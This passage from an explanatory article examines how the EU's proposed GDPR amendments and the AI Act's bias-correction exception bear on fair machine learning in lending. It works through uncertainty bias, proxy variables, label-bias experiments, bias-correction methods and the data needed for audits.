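The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" that it was dropped (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Mondaq's *EU digital omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* called the change the most controversial part of the leaked version. The published proposal still added two exceptions to Article 9, one for developing and operating AI and one for biometric identity checks.

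It also rewrote Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the new version for no longer being framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states restored that framing in their first compromise text, and EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, kept one of the Commission's changes to Article 22. Under its recital 38, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for an online lender to automate its decisions, but it would not relax the conditions in Article 22(4) for basing them on sensitive data. Tar (2026), in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, reported that the draft lacked support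 and that its sponsors withdrew it from a meeting of ambassadors.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps a narrow exception to Article 9 for AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that sensitive data are allowed in training data only as a remnant that nobody collected on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, also lists biometric verification among the permitted uses but does not discuss Article 22, so it is less clear what happened to June's recital 38.

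The exception for remnants is a partial concession to Goodman and Flaxman's case, since it rests on the assumption that developers cannot find and remove all the sensitive data in a large training set. It would not help the postcode lender, because the June draft excluded from it sensitive data that a system receives while in use, as well as any processing for which such data are necessary. Article 22(4) also accepts only two of the exceptions in Article 9, so a new one would not satisfy it unless lawmakers added it to those two.

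None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own, which it expects to do in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree, Articles 9 and 22 apply as the EU adopted them in 2016, and so does the Court's broad reading of what data can reveal.

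## Small groups, uncertain predictions and the task for fair machine learning

Goodman and Flaxman's two interpretations both concern which variables a model receives. In version 3 of their paper, they added a disadvantage called uncertainty bias, which depends on how much data the model has about each group. It requires that a group is underrepresented in the sample, which makes predictions about its members less certain, and that the decision rule is risk averse, so it favours predictions with narrow confidence intervals.

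The word "underrepresented" in the first condition is slightly misleading. Goodman and Flaxman explain in a footnote that even a random sample that includes a minority at exactly its share of the population can meet the condition. Public health researchers sometimes include extra members of minorities for this reason.

### The loan simulation

To illustrate the bias, Goodman and Flaxman repeatedly generated artificial datasets of 500 people, varying the share who were non-white. Everyone, white or non-white, had a 95% chance of repaying a loan. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimated each person's chance of repayment from the data. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of that estimate's 95% confidence interval was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population.

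A short calculation gives almost the same threshold. Logistic regression works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 2.944 for a probability of 95% and 2.197 for 90%. The estimate for a group of n people can therefore be uncertain by at most 0.747. Its standard error is 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the group needs

n ≥ (1.96/0.747)² / (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 145 people.

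That is 29% of 500. The paper does not specify how its intervals were computed. A plain interval on the probability scale needs only about 73 people, or 15% of the sample, so the published 30% suggests an interval based on log-odds.

The calculation also shows that the number of people in the group matters, not their share of the dataset. In a dataset of 5,000, the same 145 people are 2.9% of the total, so a minority of 5% would get loans. Goodman and Flaxman's 30% threshold therefore applies to small datasets, and a large bank is unlikely to have this problem with a broad category such as "non-white".

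The threshold also describes a typical dataset. The observed repayment rate varies by chance, and with the log-odds interval even a group of 250 would fail the test in nearly one dataset in five. A lender that followed this rule would sometimes refuse the white applicants too.

The bias disappears if the lender uses its best estimate of the repayment rate, which is about 95% for both groups. Caution is partly justified, because an error in a group's estimate affects every loan to that group. But the lender could also make a limited number of loans to the smaller group and learn from them.

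### Whether deleting variables helps

In Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, deleting group membership from the data removes uncertainty bias, although they describe the bias as a challenge that "purging variables from the dataset does not address". Group membership is the only characteristic they describe, so if the lender deletes it, the model has one estimate for all 500 people. The lower end of the interval is 92.7%, and everyone gets a loan.

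Their claim holds only if other inputs separate the groups. Suppose the 500 people are 400 white and 100 non-white borrowers, and the lender replaces race with district. The north has 80 non-white and 40 white residents, and everyone else lives in the south. With only 120 records, the north falls just short of the lender's threshold, at 89.3%, while the south passes easily. The lender therefore refuses 80% of non-white applicants and 10% of white ones. District has no connection with repayment in this example, so the lender could drop it without losing accuracy, which was not true of the postcode in the invented town.

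If the lender removed every input that carries information about race, alone or in combination, the intervals could no longer differ systematically by race. Uncertainty bias is therefore a further problem for the minimal interpretation but not for the maximal one. The difficulty with the maximal interpretation is still that nobody can remove all of those inputs.

The bias is more plausible for narrow categories. Goodman and Flaxman point out that real classifiers combine characteristics such as occupation, location and spending, and that rare combinations have very few observations. Ten occupations, twenty districts and five spending patterns make 1,000 combinations, so 100,000 records would give an average of only 100 each. Small samples matter more for a model that treats each combination separately than for a simple logistic regression. The regression estimates one effect for each occupation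 and one for each district, so it can use data from common combinations to make predictions about rare ones.

They also expected active learning, in which a system influences which new examples it learns from, to make the bias worse over time. Such a system usually selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, which would help a small group. Their expectation better fits a lender that sees repayments only on the loans it makes. If it refuses all 100 non-white applicants, it gets no new evidence about them, and the interval that led it to refuse them never narrows.

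### Unequal averages and biased records

A disadvantage from uncertainty can arise without a small group or a cautious lender. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, considers groups that differ in their average ability to repay. When data are incomplete, predictions move towards an average. If the data also reflect the difference between the groups, each group's predictions move towards that group's own average. In her model, the expected score of someone with true ability a in group g is

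(1 − γ)μ + γa,

where μ is the group's average and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Suppose that γ is one half and that the averages are 0 and −1. Two applicants with a true ability of 1 then have expected scores of 0.5 and 0, and the one from the weaker group is more likely to be refused. The lender does not need to know anyone's group for this to happen.

Reich proves that equally qualified people from both groups can have the same chance of being accepted only if the lower-average group makes up a larger share of those accepted than of those qualified, or if the predictions for that group are more accurate. She prefers the second option and tested it on a US household survey. Her model used assets, debt and income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014. Among those who did pay, people with no education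 beyond high school were less likely to be approved at every cut-off. Adding detailed data about this group, including food security and participation in social programmes, raised their approval rate and left the other group's almost unchanged. The simulated lender also earned more, before subtracting the cost of collecting the data.

Paying household bills is only a stand-in for repaying a loan, and the gain was smaller when the lender accepted nearly everyone. Still, Reich's remedy is the opposite of purging, because it uses a richer model for the disadvantaged group. If the groups were ethnic, this would be awkward under the GDPR, because the lender would have to know who belongs to the disadvantaged group before using that model.

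Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how much small numbers matter compared with other faults in the data. Using seven datasets, they damaged the training data in controlled ways, trained models without the sensitive characteristic as an input, and tested them on undamaged data. They created underrepresentation by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group, and label bias by changing favourable outcomes in that group's records to unfavourable ones. They then measured the difference between the groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a favourable true outcome for whom the model predicts one.

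| Dataset and characteristic | Original data | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS reoffending, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
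| US employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The last column shows how well the other inputs together predict the characteristic, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In most of these datasets, removing the whole group made little difference. Changing the labels often did great harm, mainly where proxies were strong. A model cannot easily learn to treat a group worse if its inputs do not predict who belongs to it. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely related to the characteristic, label bias did less harm. This supports a limited version of the maximal interpretation, in which a developer who distrusts the historical decisions drops the strongest proxies.

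Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that with mild label bias it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training altogether. This finding is weaker, because for most datasets the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The experiment also doesn't refute uncertainty bias, because none of the models had a risk-averse decision rule. It does suggest that having few examples of a group does less harm when the decision ignores the width of the confidence interval. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend keeping scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing.

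### Correcting a biased classifier

Goodman and Flaxman called the difficulties the GDPR creates for machine learning "good problems to have". They wanted researchers to build algorithms that are transparent and fair as well as efficient. They cited existing tools for detecting and correcting bias but did not explain how any of them worked.

One is from the same 2010 paper by Calders and Verwer that supplied the remark about postcodes. It adapts naive Bayes, a simple classifier that starts from how common approval is and then adjusts for each of the applicant's characteristics as if they were unrelated. Calders and Verwer proposed three versions. The second works as follows:

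1. Divide the past records by group and train a separate model on each.
2. Score all applicants with their own group's model and compare the approval rates.
3. If the models approve fewer people in total than the records did, slightly raise the starting rate of approval for the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, slightly lower it for the favoured group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the approval rates are equal.

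The prejudiced loan officers in the invented town approved 450 people from group A and 150 from group B. If the lender has enough other information to rank the applicants within each group, this method produces about 300 approvals from each. That is a good result here because both groups repay equally well. If they did not, equal approval rates would mean refusing some people who are more likely to repay than others who get loans.

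The method also has a legal problem. The lender must know each new applicant's group and choose a model accordingly, so the decision is openly based on ethnic origin. Article 22(4) would therefore restrict the corrected system even under the minimal interpretation, which does not restrict the uncorrected one. Using different standards for the two groups could also be direct discrimination under equality law.

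No single method has replaced it. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalising true positive rates instead of approval rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. A lender can do this by setting a different cut-off for each group on any model that produces scores, but, as with Calders and Verwer's models, the lender must know each applicant's group. Reich simulated such cut-offs on the household survey. They closed the gap, partly by lowering the approval rate of creditworthy people in the better-off group, and often reduced the lender's profit. Methods were scarce in 2016, but Ceccon and colleagues have since written of hundreds of fairness algorithms and noted that developers lack guidelines for choosing among them.

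### What an explanation can show

Goodman and Flaxman called for explanations that at least show how inputs relate to predictions. For example, an explanation should show which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

The first question is much easier to answer. Linear models are simple enough to read directly, and for complex ones Goodman and Flaxman pointed to a method by Datta, Sen and Zick that measures each input's influence on a model without examining its internal workings. Applied to the postcode lender's model, the method would show that its decisions depend entirely on district. It would not show that district stands in for ethnic origin, because that is a fact about who lives in the town. Answering the question about minorities requires the same missing fact, since the model has no input for minority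 status.

An explanation also cannot show whether a lender is fair. A lender could truthfully say "We refused you because you live in the north" whether northerners default more often or the model has copied the decisions of prejudiced loan officers. Explanations still narrow the search for a proxy, as the short list of criteria did in the Dutch student grant checks, but finding the proxy also requires data on people's origins.

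Explanation would be more useful against uncertainty bias. If a lender predicted a 95% chance of repayment but refused the loan because it had too few records of similar people, an applicant who learned this could see that the problem was the lender's data. They could then offer more evidence or ask for a human decision under Article 22(3). This works only if the explanation includes the inputs, the prediction and the interval around it.

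### Audits need the data that Article 9 restricts

Goodman's follow-up article, *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), covers both removing sensitive data and auditing. The two conflict, because a lender that never records ethnic origin cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups. Most of the methods discussed here also need such data, including the proxy measure used by Ceccon and colleagues.

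Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, describes the same dilemma in recruitment. Employers can check for bias by age and gender fairly easily, since neither is a special category. To check for bias by ethnic origin, they need an exception to Article 9. Consent is a poor one, because data protection regulators do not regard a job applicant's consent as freely given when the employer has so much more power.

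Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created a way around this by allowing providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them) to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its credit software can now rely on the exception.

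The organisation may process these data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit their re-use, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, control who has access and record why it needed the data. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

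Article 4a permits audits but does not require them. The high-risk rules, which include a duty to look for bias in training data, apply only from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article expressly creates no obligation for systems that are not high-risk.

Recital 9 of the amending regulation sets out the argument for the wider exception. Correcting bias protects people from discrimination and is therefore a substantial public interest, which connects it to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk list. The European Union's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and wrongly keeps some groups from getting them.

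The argument against such exceptions is that each one gives more people access to more sensitive data. The EU's data protection authorities supported the extension in January 2026 but wanted strict limits to prevent abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the digital omnibus* reports that they objected to the Commission's proposed standard of "necessary" processing and asked for "strict necessity", which the final text adopted. Ruohonen, writing about the older version, had practical doubts because many software engineers lack the security knowledge needed to meet the conditions, and because developers often retrain models after launch, which is hard to reconcile with deleting the data after a correction.

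The deletion rule also suits corrections that need ethnic origin only while the lender is building the model. Calders and Verwer's two models and Hardt's separate cut-offs need it for every new applicant, so the lender would never stop needing the data. The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits harder. Ruohonen concludes that a developer could not share such data with overseas specialists in bias. Algorithm Audit avoided this difficulty in the Netherlands by using group-level figures from the national statistics office. Where such figures are available, an organisation may not qualify for the exception, because other data would be enough.

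A lender that meets every condition may process the data, but it still has to collect them. Applicants who suspect discrimination have good reason not to state their ethnic origin on a loan form.

### Algorithms compared with people

Goodman and Flaxman nevertheless believed that algorithms, "properly applied", can be more accurate, more transparent and fairer than the people they replace. They argued that researchers can find and correct discrimination in some kinds of algorithmic profiling, but that human judgement is harder to correct. They cited studies of irrelevant and unethical influences on human decisions.

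The Dutch student grant checks give this view some support. The employees' choices were far more uneven than the risk score. Algorithm Audit traced the score's disparity to particular criteria but did not explain the employees' choices. But an algorithm's discrimination is easier to correct only if someone measures it, and DUO did not do so for over ten years.
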